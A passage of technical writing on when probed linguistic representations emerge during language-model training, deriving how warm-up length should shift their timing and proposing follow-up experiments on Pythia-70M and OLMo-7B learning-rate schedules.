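One result suggests that the length of the training schedule has little effect on when early representations form. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) followed nine linguistic and reasoning tasks through 2 million training steps, with five seeds, in an encoder model, which reads text in both directions. The model learned syntax rapidly, after about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training. Pythia's linguistic probes also come close to their final scores by about step 10,000, which is 7% of its much shorter run. If representations formed after a fixed share of the schedule,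 the two step counts should be very different. The comparison does not show the effect of the warm-up, whose length is not necessarily proportional to that of the run.

A short experiment could test the warm-up. If the learning rate rises in a straight line to a peak of η over W steps, the sum of all the learning rates up to step t is

S = ηt² / (2W)

This sum is a rough measure of how far the weights can have moved. If a representation forms when S reaches a certain value, it forms at step

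t = √(2WS/η)

and doubling the warm-up delays it by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. For example, a date of step 1,000 would move to about step 1,410. If only the amount of text matters, the date would stay at step 1,000. Pythia-70M's step-0 weights and its training text are public, so the experiment would require only a few thousand steps of new training with a longer warm-up. The new run would have to save a checkpoint every 100 steps or so, because Pythia's public ones are too far apart to detect a change of this size. Repeating the original schedule with equally frequent checkpoints would provide the comparison.

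A different experiment could test whether the learning-rate schedule explains why some representations form late in training. Researchers could continue training the first-generation OLMo-7B from one checkpoint in two runs on the same text, one with a constant learning rate and one with a rate that falls to zero. Ai2 has released the batches and optimiser state along with the weights, so both runs could resume exactly from that checkpoint. If the score of a coordinate or binding probe improves only as the rate falls, the schedule caused the improvement. The runs would also show how much of the improvement during OLMo 2's mid-training could come from the falling rate without any change in the data.
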